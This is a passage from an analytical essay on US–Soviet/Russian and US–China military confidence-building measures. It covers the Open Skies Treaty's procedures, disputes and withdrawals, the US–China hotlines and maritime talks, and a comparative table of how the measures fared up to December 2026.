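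*The Open Skies Treaty* (Woolf, 2021), a Congressional Research Service brief, reports that Soviet leaders considered the flights espionage and thought the United States had more to gain from them. They were probably right that the United States would gain more. A Soviet officer could already learn a great deal about the United States from newspapers, maps and published budgets, while the Soviet Union closed whole cities to foreigners and published little about its forces. Washington therefore had more to learn from aerial photographs than Moscow did. Secrecy also hid Soviet weakness. In the mid-1950s, Americans greatly overestimated the number of Soviet long-range bombers. Photographs would have corrected that estimate, which might have calmed Washington but would also have shown how little Moscow had to strike back with.

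President George H. W. Bush used similar reasoning when he revived the proposal in May 1989. He thought the Soviets would learn little from flying over a country as open as the United States, whereas "we had much to learn about the Soviet Union" (quoted in Masters, *Open Skies*). Bush also saw the offer as a test of whether Mikhail Gorbachev's new openness was genuine. He extended it to every member of NATO and the Warsaw Pact at the suggestion of Canadian Prime Minister Brian Mulroney.

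Talks began in Ottawa in February 1990. The Soviet government again resisted opening its whole territory to flights, and agreement came only under the new Russian government. Twenty-four states signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. By then satellites had been photographing Russia for about three decades, so the flights threatened fewer secrets than they would have in 1955.

Even so, the treaty took almost ten years to enter into force. It needed 20 ratifications, including one from every state that had to accept eight or more flights a year, according to NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*. Russia was one of these states, and many Russians still saw the treaty as legalised spying. Meanwhile, the signatories made about 400 trial flights. Sokov (2021), in *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, thinks the trials helped persuade Moscow of the treaty's value, especially as Russia's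 spy satellite fleet was shrinking.

### One flight, step by step

The treaty's rules are detailed because each step has to give the observers a useful view without letting them collect more than the host agreed to show. The OSCE's *Open Skies* and Woolf describe most of the procedure:

1. Each state has a yearly quota of flights it may make and another of flights it must accept. These depend on its area, population and military importance, among other things. The United States had a quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus, which the treaty treated as one. No other state had more than 12. The parties share out the coming year's flights each autumn, by consensus.
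2. The observing state uses its own aircraft, borrows one or joins another state's flight. The host can insist on providing the aircraft itself.
3. At least 72 hours before arriving, the observers give notice of where they will land. The host has 24 hours to acknowledge this, and all the other parties receive the notice too.
4. The host's specialists inspect the aircraft and its sensors. Bell and Wier write that they all but take the aircraft apart.
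5. The observers present a plan with the route and altitude, about a day before take-off. The host may propose changes for weather or safety, but it can't close off any area, however secret. The one exception is a strip 10 kilometres wide along the border with a state outside the treaty.
6. Officers from the host country fly with the observers. The whole visit may last no more than 96 hours.
7. Both sides sign a report, which goes to all parties within seven days. Observers and host each receive the images, and any other party can buy copies.

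The treaty also limits how much detail the sensors can record. Photographs and video can have a resolution no finer than 30 centimetres, infrared scans 50 centimetres and radar images 3 metres. If a photograph is divided into 30-centimetre squares, a tank about 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers roughly 23 by 12 of them, which is enough to tell it from a truck but not to study its electronics. On a radar image divided into 3-metre squares, the tank would cover two or three. Radar works through cloud and in darkness, but the parties have used only photographs and video.

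### What aircraft added to satellites

According to Woolf, most analysts in 1992 expected the United States to learn little from the flights that it had not already learned from its satellites. The flights mainly benefited the many members that had no observation satellites. A small state on Russia's border could request a flight of its own instead of depending on the United States' willingness to share its pictures.

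The images also had some value for the United States. Officials could show them to other governments without the clearance that satellite photographs require because they can reveal how good the satellites are. Moscow also could not easily call the images forgeries, because Russian officers were on board the flights and Russia kept its own copy.

Aircraft can also fly under cloud and turn back for a second look, while a satellite has to follow its orbit. The host knows at least three days before the observers land that an aircraft is coming, but gets only 24 hours' notice of the route. Bell and Wier compare those 24 hours with the three or four days' warning of a satellite pass, which overstates the difference. The host has time to cancel a sensitive test or put a few missiles under cover, but it would find it much harder to hide a new barracks or a division in the field.

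Commercial satellites have since reduced the treaty's value as a source of pictures. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives their resolution as 25 centimetres, slightly sharper than the treaty allows. Satellites proved a good substitute for the flights, at least for detecting a large army. In the winter of 2021–22, after flights over Russia had stopped, private companies published images online of Russian forces massing around Ukraine.

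Satellites can't replace the contact between crews. Alexander Graef, a researcher in Hamburg, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the flights mattered because officers from rival forces sat together in one aircraft and dealt with each other every day. Nuclear Watch New Mexico reposted the 2020 article containing the interview, *What the United States loses by quitting the Open Skies treaty*. Contact between crews plausibly built some trust among the people involved, as the yearly naval reviews did. There is little evidence that this trust spread to their governments, whose relations worsened throughout the 2010s while the crews kept flying together.

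### The record in numbers

Published totals range from 500 flights to 1,580, mainly because they refer to different dates. The earliest comes from the OSCE's *500th flight marks milestone in Open Skies treaty* (2008). The State Department announced the thousandth flight in September 2013, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies Hits Milestone*. Russia's foreign ministry gave the highest figure when it left, as reported in VOV World's *Russia officially withdraws from Open Skies Treaty*. In order of date, the counts form a consistent series:

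| Up to | Flights since 2002 | Yearly average since the previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | 500 | About 75 | OSCE |
| December 2011 | 836 | About 100 | OSCE |
| September 2013 | 1,000 | About 100 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| December 2018 | 1,426 | About 80 | Bell and Wier |
| October 2019 | 1,500 | About 80 | Woolf |
| December 2021 | 1,580 | About 40 | VOV World |

The trial flights before 2002 are not included. The average fell after 2013 because there were no regular flights in 2018, and fell again during the pandemic.

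The United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States, according to a State Department estimate that Woolf cites. Sokov gives 181 American flights over Russia and Belarus and 77 Russian flights over the United States, a ratio of about 2.4. These counts come from data that Graef and Moritz Kütt obtained from a NATO source and published in 2020. The State Department's estimate dates from 2016 or earlier, so later flights may explain part of the difference.

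Counts of flights over Russia also differ. Bell and Wier report more than 500 by the United States and its allies, while the Russian ministry counted 449 by all parties. The higher figure may include flights over Belarus or the trial flights.

This imbalance partly reflects choice, since Russia's quota was as large as America's. Russia also had many more neighbours to watch in Europe. The Russian ministry reported that Russia made 646 flights over all other members combined, almost 200 more than they made over Russia. Soviet leaders in 1955 had feared an exchange in which the other side did most of the observing, but by this count Russia flew more observation flights than any other member. However, NATO states often shared a flight, and each could buy the pictures from the others' flights, so a simple count understates what they learned about Russia.

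The treaty also allows extra flights when a state invites them. In 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, Ukraine invited observers to help monitor activity near its border with Russia. Bell and Wier report that the United States and its allies used more than ten flights over Ukraine and Russia that year to photograph Russian forces and their movements. They could share the pictures with other European governments without the usual delays. The United States flew over Ukraine again in December 2018, after Russian forces attacked Ukrainian ships near the Sea of Azov.

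The flights over Ukraine probably best show that the treaty was useful in a crisis. They gave governments shared evidence about Russian troops while Moscow was denying its role in the war, though they did not stop the fighting.

### Kaliningrad, Georgia and a missed exercise

One of the main disputes was over flights along Russia's borders with the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which Russia recognised as independent states after its 2008 war with Georgia. Neither belongs to the treaty, so from 2010 Russia applied the 10-kilometre rule there. Most other members regard the regions as part of Georgia, which does belong to the treaty. If they had accepted the restriction, they would have seemed to accept Russia's view of where Georgia ends, and Russia could hardly drop it without seeming to abandon that view.

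Georgia responded in 2012 by banning Russian flights over its territory. In late 2017 it refused to support any distribution of quotas that included a Russian flight over Georgia, according to BITS (2018), a Berlin research centre. The parties decide by consensus, so this one objection prevented all regular flights in 2018. Russia offered that year to lift its restriction if Georgia would allow Russian flights, but the two countries did not agree.

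Kaliningrad caused another long dispute. In April 2014 a Polish flight covered about 1,500 kilometres over this heavily armed territory, which is about 200 kilometres across. Russia said the zigzag route had disrupted civilian air traffic, and limited later flights there to 500 kilometres. It argued that observers could still cover Kaliningrad more densely than Alaska, where the United States had its own limits. Other members replied that the treaty set no such limit for Kaliningrad. In February 2020 Russia let Estonia, Lithuania and the United States fly 505 kilometres. This small concession may have been meant to influence the debate in Washington over whether to leave the treaty.

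In 2019 Russia also refused part of a Canadian–American flight over a large military exercise, Tsentr-2019. It cited flight safety and said the United States had turned down another time slot. Busy airspace is a reasonable concern, but a large exercise is one of the main things neighbours want to see, so the refusal was harder to reconcile with the treaty's purpose than a small cut in flight distance over Kaliningrad.

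In 2017 the United States began to retaliate by shortening Russian flights over Hawaii and stopping Russian crews from staying overnight at two air force bases. Russia then reduced the number of airfields that American observers could use. In September 2018 the United States blocked approval of a new Russian aircraft and its digital cameras, although the treaty allows such upgrades. It dropped its objection within weeks.

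The treaty's commission in Vienna settled some complaints, including one about altitude limits over Chechnya. But in the dispute over Kaliningrad and Hawaii, each side responded to a restriction by imposing another. The incidents-at-sea reviews had avoided this problem because neither navy wanted dangerous encounters, whereas under Open Skies each government could hurt the other by letting it see less.

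### The American exit

On 21 May 2020 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 November. Davis notes in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that by starting the six-month notice period in May, the administration ensured the United States would be out whoever won that autumn's presidential election.

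Washington argued that Russia had broken the treaty, over Kaliningrad, the Georgian border and the refused flight, and that it was using its own flights to choose targets. Michael Pompeo, the Secretary of State, said that Russia appeared to be collecting images of critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe for attacks with precision weapons, and had "weaponized" the treaty. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had made a similar complaint to Congress in 2016, before Trump took office.

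The complaints about access were partly justified. Other members shared them, though none thought them serious enough to endanger the treaty, and most of Russia remained open to observers. The targeting argument is weaker. Aerial photographs of ports and power stations could help an attacker, but Russia could use its own satellites or buy commercial images at least as sharp. Sokov points out that Pompeo's argument resembled the Soviet objection in 1955 that openness mainly helps the enemy.

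American interest had been declining. The two US aircraft dated from the 1960s, and in 2017 the United States completed only 64% of its planned flights over Russia. Congress had limited funding for new aircraft, although in 2018 it provided nearly $150 million for two replacements. James Mattis, then Secretary of Defense, wanted to modernise the aircraft and stay in the treaty. Sokov blames successive US administrations for treating disputes as demands that Russia had to meet in full, and argues that most of the disputes could have been resolved. That seems fair, though Russia didn't relax its Kaliningrad limit until early 2020, which was probably too late.

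Twelve European governments said they regretted the US decision to withdraw and would keep to the treaty. Losing the treaty mattered more to them than to the United States, which could still rely on its satellites.

### Russia's demand and exit

At first Russia said the treaty was still useful. Russian experts pointed out that only about 14% of Russia's flights were over the United States, so it would lose relatively little by staying. But Russia feared that the United States would close its own territory to flights while still getting pictures of Russia from its allies.

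In November 2020 Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, asked the remaining members to promise in writing that they would not give Washington data from flights over Russia and that Russia could still fly over American bases on their territory. According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Moscow submitted a draft decision to the treaty's commission, which was due to discuss it on 25 January 2021. But on 22 December Russia demanded that the others accept the draft in legally binding form by 1 January. Sixteen European states refused on 30 December, though they were willing to keep talking. On 15 January Russia announced that it had begun the domestic procedures for leaving.

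The treaty already restricts the images to its members, but Russia had reason to worry that NATO allies would tell the United States, which had left the treaty, what they learned from the images. A promise not to do so could not have stopped the allies, and it would have been of little use to Russia, which could not have checked whether they kept it. Sokov thinks Moscow mainly wanted a political commitment from the Europeans and lost whatever chance it had of getting one by issuing an ultimatum.

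Russia continued to say it might stay if the United States returned. President Biden had criticised the withdrawal as a candidate, but his administration concluded that rejoining would send "the wrong message" while Russia was violating the treaty. Rejoining would also probably have required the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. On 27 May 2021 the United States told Russia it would not rejoin. Russia gave formal notice on 18 June and left on 18 December.

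Russia invaded Ukraine ten weeks after leaving the treaty, but the timing is weak evidence that it left to hide its preparations. It had started the withdrawal process eleven months before the exit and had remained open to an American return. Its pandemic quarantine rules had also made flights over its territory practically impossible since late 2020, so the treaty had stopped providing a view of Russia a year before Russia formally left.

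### Flights without the two main rivals

The treaty remains in force among 32 states. Their representatives meet monthly in Vienna and review the quotas each year, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*. They held a review conference there in October 2025.

Treaty members also still conduct observation flights. In July 2025 Portugal led a flight over Bosnia and Herzegovina with officers from Spain, Romania, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. According to the Spanish defence staff's *The Spanish Verification Unit Participates in an ‘Open Skies’ Observation Flight* (EMAD, 2025), Bosnian officers inspected the Romanian aircraft before it flew 711.5 kilometres and took 600 images, mainly of military sites. A French and German team with three partners was due to fly over the same country the following week. Bosnia's defence ministry announced further flights for June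 and September 2026, according to FENA's *Bosnia and Herzegovina to host international Open Skies observation flight* (2026) and *Open Skies observation flight over BiH scheduled for September 7–11* (2026).

Bosnia is a common destination largely because few others are left. NATO members do not fly over one another, and 28 of the 32 parties now belong to NATO. The other four are Belarus, Bosnia, Georgia and Ukraine. Ukraine is at war. Belarus says it wants to remain a party, but it used to rely on Russian aircraft and has none of its own. When it asked Germany and Romania about using their aircraft, both replied that talks were impossible in the current circumstances, according to *MFA* (2025), a report by the Belarusian state news agency BelTA. Belarus's foreign ministry estimates that the two withdrawals reduced the area the treaty covers by 80%.

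The remaining members still use three aircraft and keep their crews in practice. If Russia ever returned, flights over its territory could resume sooner than if the parties had to negotiate a new treaty and build a fleet. For now, the treaty lets NATO states regularly observe Bosnian bases but not Russian ones.

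## Similar measures between the United States and China

The Soviet-era measures all came from one rivalry, so their record may owe a lot to conditions specific to that rivalry. The United States and China offer a second test. Since 1998 they have set up their own versions of the hotline, the yearly naval review and the rules for encounters at sea. China has repeatedly broken off military talks when relations worsened, often over Taiwan, and has refused American calls during crises. The two armed forces now meet regularly again. In September 2026 their governments promised a memorandum on military crisis communications, but there is no evidence that they had signed it by early December.

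### Looser copies

The two defence departments signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement on 19 January 1998. American negotiators kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because the phrase suggested a Cold War relationship, according to the December 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. Like the US–Soviet naval agreement of 1972, it has the two sides take turns hosting yearly meetings and keep the details private. But it was mainly a forum, and it left out the special signals that American and Soviet captains used to tell each other what they were about to do. Detailed rules of conduct came only in 2014 and 2015.

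The 1998 agreement also had less political weight. Warner and Gorshkov signed for their governments in 1972, while the later agreement commits only two defence ministries. The Naval Institute article argues that one ministry's signature apparently doesn't bind the rest of the Chinese state, and that the central government has ordered the ministry several times to break off contacts it had agreed to. The article therefore recommends an agreement between governments instead. That might help a little, because a suspension would be more conspicuous, but leaders who control the armed forces could still order one.

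The United States and China set up a telephone line between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. In 2015 they added procedures for using the defence line in a crisis. A 2017 agreement set up direct communication between senior officers of the two joint staffs, which U.S. Indo-Pacific Command described as a way to reduce the risk of miscalculation.

The telephone lines between the United States and China work only if the other side is willing to answer. American and Chinese officials arrange calls beforehand, and a Chinese officer probably needs political approval before saying anything of substance. The Washington–Moscow hotline carries text, so operators receive a message at any hour, whether or not their leader wants to hear from the sender. Kosygin could have ignored Johnson's message about the *Saratoga*'s aircraft, but he would still have received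 it.

The rules for encounters between ships and aircraft were the closest copy of a Cold War measure. Chuck Hagel, the US Secretary of Defense, and General Chang Wanquan, the Chinese defence minister, signed a memorandum on them in November 2014, with an annex on ships. The memorandum repeats the 1972 ban on simulating attacks by aiming guns or other weapons, and extends it to fire-control radars, which guide weapons to a target. It relies on a code for signals between ships that 21 Pacific navies had endorsed at Qingdao in April 2014. An annex on aircraft, added in September 2015, says crews should avoid rude language and gestures.

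| US–China arrangement | US–Soviet model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime consultative agreement, 1998 | Yearly reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Defence ministries signed it, and it began without detailed rules |
| Presidents' line, 1998, and defence line, 2008 | Hotline, 1963 | Voice calls, which the other side can decline |
| Rules for ships and aircraft, 2014–15 | Conduct rules of 1972 | Not legally binding |
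| No standing agreement on missile launches | Launch notification agreement, 1988 | China decides each time whether to give notice |

### The collision of April 2001

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese F-8 fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea, and the Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed without permission at Lingshui air base on Hainan island, and China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths, 2010), a study for the US Naval War College, concludes that the 1998 agreement appears to have done nothing to prevent the collision or resolve the dispute.

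The agreement had at least two chances to help. The United States had complained in December 2000 that Chinese fighters were flying too close, but the dangerous passes continued. After the collision, American officials spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officers, who would not take their calls. The US ambassador eventually settled the matter with a carefully worded letter of regret. The two militaries held a special meeting under the agreement in Guam that September, too late to affect the crisis.

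China had behaved similarly in May 1999, after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade. President Jiang Zemin refused to speak to President Clinton for about a week, although a direct line between the two presidents had been set up a year earlier. But the United States has also cut contacts to show displeasure. After the 2001 collision, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld sharply reduced military exchanges with China and insisted on approving them case by case.

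In March 2009 Chinese vessels confronted the *Impeccable*, an unarmed American surveillance ship. Griffiths describes searchlights shone on its bridge at night, a military aircraft flying low overhead, and civilian-crewed trawlers manoeuvring close to it, apparently under official direction. The 1972 agreement would have forbidden a Soviet warship to use searchlights this way, but it would not have applied to a trawler.

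A call between senior officers seems to have helped in October 2020. American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US attack in the weeks before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, and told him that no attack was coming. Milley called again in January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol. It is unclear how worried Chinese leaders were, and the account comes from the American side. Still, Milley used the October call to correct a specific misreading, much as Johnson had used the hotline in 1967. Li took the call even though relations were already poor.

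### Pelosi's visit and the balloon

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 August 2022. China claims the island and objects to official foreign contact with it. China responded with large exercises and fired ballistic missiles into the waters around Taiwan. On 5 August it cancelled three sets of meetings with the United States: talks between regional commanders, the yearly defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings.

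Torre News' *US and China to reopen military hotlines* (2025) describes Beijing's cuts to military contacts as removing a key means of de-escalation. Beijing dropped the meetings on safety at sea in the week when ships and aircraft were most likely to get in each other's way, though the two defence ministers still met in Cambodia that November.

During the *Harlan County* affair in 1980, the Pentagon's lawyer argued that cancelling a safety review mainly hurts the side with a complaint. The prospect of losing a review therefore deters a government only if it has complaints of its own. American and Soviet ships harassed each other, so both navies had something to raise. American forces patrol close to China much more often than Chinese forces patrol close to the United States, and most complaints about dangerous flying come from Washington, so Beijing gave up less by cancelling. Political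 anger disrupted the US–Soviet reviews too. Caspar Weinberger postponed the 1985 meeting from May to November after the killing of Major Nicholson, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article. The US–China maritime talks, by contrast, did not resume for twenty months.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Washington said the balloon was collecting intelligence, and Beijing called it a stray weather balloon. Soon afterwards Lloyd Austin, the Secretary of Defense, asked for a secure call with Wei Fenghe, China's defence minister. Beijing declined, and its defence ministry later said that the shooting had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

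The refusal probably did not add much danger, because the balloon was already down and diplomats were still in touch. Washington had also just postponed Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing. But declining a call about a military incident is different from postponing a visit. If the next incident were a collision with survivors in the water, a refusal could matter a great deal.

Li Shangfu, who replaced Wei in March, had been under American sanctions since 2018 for buying Russian weapons. Washington kept the sanctions in place, and Li declined to meet Austin at a conference in Singapore in June. While both were there, a Chinese warship in the Taiwan Strait cut across the path of the American destroyer *Chung-Hoon* at a distance of about 150 yards.

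### Resumption and a missile test

President Xi Jinping agreed to reopen the military channels when he met President Biden near San Francisco in November 2023. The senior officers of the two joint staffs spoke in December, and the maritime talks resumed in Hawaii the following April.

Dangerous flying also decreased. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The intercepts began to increase before Beijing suspended the maritime talks, and American commanders reported a sharp fall early in 2024, before the talks resumed. The talks therefore probably had little to do with either change. Admiral Samuel Paparo, quoted in the Naval Institute article, believed that Chinese crews had been ordered to be more aggressive. If so, an order to stop would explain the fall better than any discussion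 among naval officers.

On 25 September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific, its first such test over the open ocean since 1980. The Pentagon said it had received some advance notice, called this a step in the right direction and asked for a regular arrangement for giving such notice. Japan complained that it had received no notice of a missile test.

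This was less than the 1988 agreement requires of the United States and Russia, which must notify each other of every long-range launch. A voluntary notice can still reassure the officers who receive it. But if China announces only some launches, they can infer little from a missing notice, since China may have chosen not to send one. China has had a notification agreement with Russia since 2009, so it doesn't object to such agreements in principle. It may want to avoid a formal one with the United States because that could lead to demands for more information about its growing arsenal.

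In November 2024 Dong Jun, Li's successor, declined to meet Austin in Laos after new American arms sales to Taiwan. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes this as the first such breakdown in a year. But the two militaries still held their annual maritime safety meeting that month. Beijing had cancelled that meeting in 2022 in anger over Taiwan, but this time it refused only the ministers' meeting. This is only one case, but it resembles how Washington handled its reviews with the Soviets after the invasion of Afghanistan, when the naval delegations kept meeting but gave up the banquets.

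### When should rivals talk?

American officials generally argue that military channels matter most when relations are worst. Austin told the Singapore conference in 2023 that dialogue was a necessity rather than a reward. Chinese officials have more often treated good relations as a condition for talks, so the defence ministry could cite the atmosphere when it refused a call. In Beijing's view, agreeing to talk after an American provocation would suggest that the provocation had no consequences.

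Washington's conduct doesn't entirely match its principle, as Rumsfeld's restrictions and Blinken's postponed visit show. The two governments also want different things from safety rules. The U.S. Naval Institute article explains that Washington mainly wants its crews to be safe in international waters, while Beijing also wants foreign forces to stay out of its home waters. Both accept that a coastal state has economic rights up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. China and several other states say these rights also let the coastal state restrict foreign military activity there, but the United States disagrees.

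Li Shangfu stated China's objection in Singapore. He asked why these incidents all happened near China and not near other countries, and said the best way to avoid them was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away. Rules that make patrols safer might encourage the United States to send more of them, and would imply that China accepts the American right to patrol there.

A simple calculation shows why this can be a reasonable position even for a government that dislikes accidents. Suppose each patrol costs China *s* in lost secrets and challenged authority, and carries a chance *p* of an accident that would cost it *D*. With *N* patrols a year, the total cost is:

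$$N\,(s+pD)$$

In an invented example, *s* is 9 and *pD* is 1, so each patrol does China 10 units of harm. Rules that halve the chance of an accident reduce this to 9.5. If the United States responds by sending 6% more patrols, the total harm to China rises, even though the expected number of accidents falls by almost half. Washington counts the patrols as a benefit, so it would consider the same result a clear success.

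The objection depends on whether safety rules lead to more patrols, and there is little evidence that they do. In October 2015, a month after the annex on aircraft, an American destroyer sailed close to one of China's artificial islands in the South China Sea, and more such voyages followed, but China had recently built those islands, which is enough to explain the change. The concern about legal recognition is harder to answer because it applies even if the number of patrols stays the same.

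### Ge's lessons and Pedrozo's objections

Ge, writing in a Chinese military journal in 2016, draws a similar conclusion from Soviet history, where the first lesson is to create a favourable political environment. Ge argues that US-Soviet measures developed quickly during détente and stagnated when relations soured under Reagan. This is true of most new agreements but less true of existing ones, since the naval reviews continued and the two governments improved the hotline in 1984. If Beijing required a favourable political environment for signing agreements but not for maintaining them, it would be acting much as the Soviet Union did.

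Ge also warns that concessions should be roughly equal. In Ge's view, Mikhail Gorbachev's excessive concessions to Washington weakened the Soviet Union's standing as a superpower. A Chinese officer who accepts this account has reason to be suspicious of rules that apply mostly to encounters off China's coast. Ge doubts that agreements bind governments very strongly. A government can reinterpret the text, as the Reagan administration did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, or comply in ways that defeat its purpose. For example, Ge says that American and Russian troops camouflaged themselves and hid new weapons before Open Skies flights.

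Even so, Ge recommends more confidence-building with the United States, done step by step, through private channels and beginning with easier subjects. Ge points out that Washington helped prepare for the 1972 summit by agreeing to sell the Soviet Union $136 million of grain and $125 million of mining and drilling equipment.

Chinese officials fear that rules would legitimise American patrols. In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, Raul Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer, opposes copying the 1972 agreement because he fears it would raise the standing of China's navy by treating it as an equal of the American and Soviet fleets. That might help the navy win a larger share of the Chinese defence budget. Pedrozo adds that an agreement would frame relations in Cold War terms, and that China's conduct in the South China Sea shows it would not keep its promises.

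Some of this argument is out of date. Pedrozo wrote when the Chinese navy rarely operated far from home, but it now has more ships than the American navy and sends aircraft carriers into the open Pacific. Washington can't withhold a status that China has already acquired. Chinese warships have also sailed through waters off Alaska where the United States has the same economic rights that China claims off its own coast. As such voyages become more common, Beijing may see more value in the freedom of navigation that the Soviet Navy wanted.

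Pedrozo also argues that international rules against collisions, which he says did not exist in 1972, make a new agreement unnecessary. But seafarers had such rules in 1972, and the American and Soviet navies still needed additional rules against mock attacks.

The objection about other kinds of vessel is much stronger. Pedrozo notes that Chinese law enforcement ships, small cargo ships and fishing trawlers carry out most of the harassment, and an agreement between navies would not cover them. The rules of 2014–15 have the same gap. A government can obey them with its warships and keep pressing its rival with other vessels. The legal dispute is also a serious obstacle, though perhaps not one that would prevent an agreement from working. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about innocent passage until 1989, but their naval agreement had been working for seventeen years by then.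 However, their dispute concerned narrow coastal waters, while the dispute with China covers the areas where most American patrols take place.

Publicity makes either kind of agreement harder to carry out. The U.S. Navy used to mark papers for the Soviet reviews for American and Soviet eyes only. An American diplomat who attended in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had broken the rules and would be punished. Today the Pentagon releases video of close passes. According to the Naval Institute article, a Chinese admiral would be unlikely to make such an admission once the public had seen the video. Publicity may still put some pressure on Beijing, but it probably makes the private meetings less useful.

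### An unsigned memorandum

The second Trump administration has put more effort into these channels than its early hostility to Beijing suggested. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, met Dong in Malaysia in autumn 2025 and said that relations had "never been better", according to AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*. The Watch quotes him as saying that the two had agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems. The Chinese account, in The Standard's *US seeks to reboot military channels with China after Trump Xi meet*, emphasised equality and respect.

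Robson (2026) reported in Stars and Stripes that by July 2026 a Pentagon official was calling military communication between the two countries "stronger than it has been in years". Paul Buchanan, a security analyst, told Robson that the United States had made this possible by showing resolve on trade. Ge's history suggests another explanation, that economic deals make military ones easier to reach. Both explanations fit the sequence of a trade war, a truce and then closer military contact.

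Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". It also lists the agreement to set up an AI incident channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) noted that the Chinese statement gave few details.

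Officials from both defence ministries discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that they agreed practical measures were important and discussed additional channels, but they announced no signing. Ten days later, a Chinese spokesman in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) spoke only of following through on what the presidents had agreed. According to the Russian magazine Profil, the South China Morning Post reported that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks and that negotiators hoped to finish before the presidents met in Shenzhen. That report relies on unnamed sources, but if it is right, Washington is causing the delay this time.

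Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), published the next day, describes the meeting and the military contacts around it in some detail but does not mention a signed memorandum. The presidents next expect to meet at the G20 summit in Florida, which would be an obvious occasion to sign one.

The Shanghai talks, from 18 to 20 November, were the annual meeting under the 1998 agreement and followed a working session in Hawaii in May. The US–China maritime talks are therefore now more active than the US–Russian reviews they were modelled on, which seem to have stopped in 2021. But they are taking place while relations are fairly good. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, welcomed the progress in July and in the same speech named Taiwan among four "red lines" the United States should not challenge.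 Beijing already has enough lines and procedures to take a call during a dispute over Taiwan, so a new memorandum would add most if it committed both sides to answer.

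## Which measures lasted, why, and whether they worked

The American and Chinese arrangements bring the total to ten measures. The table lists all ten alongside two general pledges of restraint from the détente era.

| Measure | Kind | What it reveals or forbids | Worst stress | Interruptions | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Communication | Reveals only what a leader chooses to write | Wars of 1967 and 1973; Ukraine since 2022 | Broken cables | Available, with no known use in the Ukraine war |
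| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | Notification | Reveals accidents and launches towards the other side | False alarm of 1979, which Washington did not report | None known | In force |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Conduct | Forbids mock attacks and dangerous manoeuvres | Flight 007 search, 1983; close passes, 2016–17 | Gaps in reviews after 2014; apparently none held since 2021 | Apparently in force |
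| Helsinki, Stockholm and Vienna rules, from 1975 | Notification and observation | Reveal large exercises and, later, data on forces | Zapad-81; invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Russia stopped visits in 2022 and data by 2023 | In force, but Russia ignores most of them |
| Launch notices, 1988, sent through the centres agreed in 1987 | Notification | Reveal the date and area of long-range missile tests | New START's suspension and expiry | A day of doubt in March 2023 | In use |
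| Open Skies, signed 1992 | Observation | Reveals almost any site from the air | Disputes over Georgia and Kaliningrad | No regular flights in 2018 | In force without the United States and Russia |
| Joint Data Exchange Center, 2000 | Communication | Would have shared warning data | Disputes over tax, liability and missile defence | Never opened | Abandoned |
| US–China maritime talks, 1998 | Communication | Reveal each side's complaints | Collision of 2001; Pelosi's visit, 2022 | Twenty months from August 2022 | Active |
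| US–China telephone lines, 1998 and 2008 | Communication | Reveal only what callers say | Crises of 1999, 2001 and 2023 | Beijing refused calls | Available; new memorandum apparently unsigned |
| US–China encounter rules, 2014–15 | Conduct | Forbid mock attacks | Risky intercepts, 2021–23 | No formal break | Apparently in place, not binding |
| *Basic Principles, 1972* | Pledge | Forbids seeking advantage at the other's expense | War of 1973; Angola; Afghanistan | Both sides disregarded it | No practical role |
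| *Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973* | Pledge | Requires urgent consultation | War of 1973 | Both sides disregarded it | No practical role |

The US and Russia still exchange launch notices despite the war in Ukraine, but the flights and the sharing of data on forces have stopped. The naval agreement seems to remain in force without its yearly reviews. The table leaves out a 1989 agreement that extended similar rules to ground troops, lasers and radio jamming. *Preventing Dangerous Military Incidents in Peacetime* studies it alongside the naval agreement, but there is little public record of its use.

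### Two pledges of restraint

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles in Moscow on 29 May 1972, four days after the heads of their navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The two governments promised to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations, and agreed that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with that aim. The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, signed in Washington on 22 June 1973, also required them to consult urgently whenever there seemed to be a risk of nuclear conflict.

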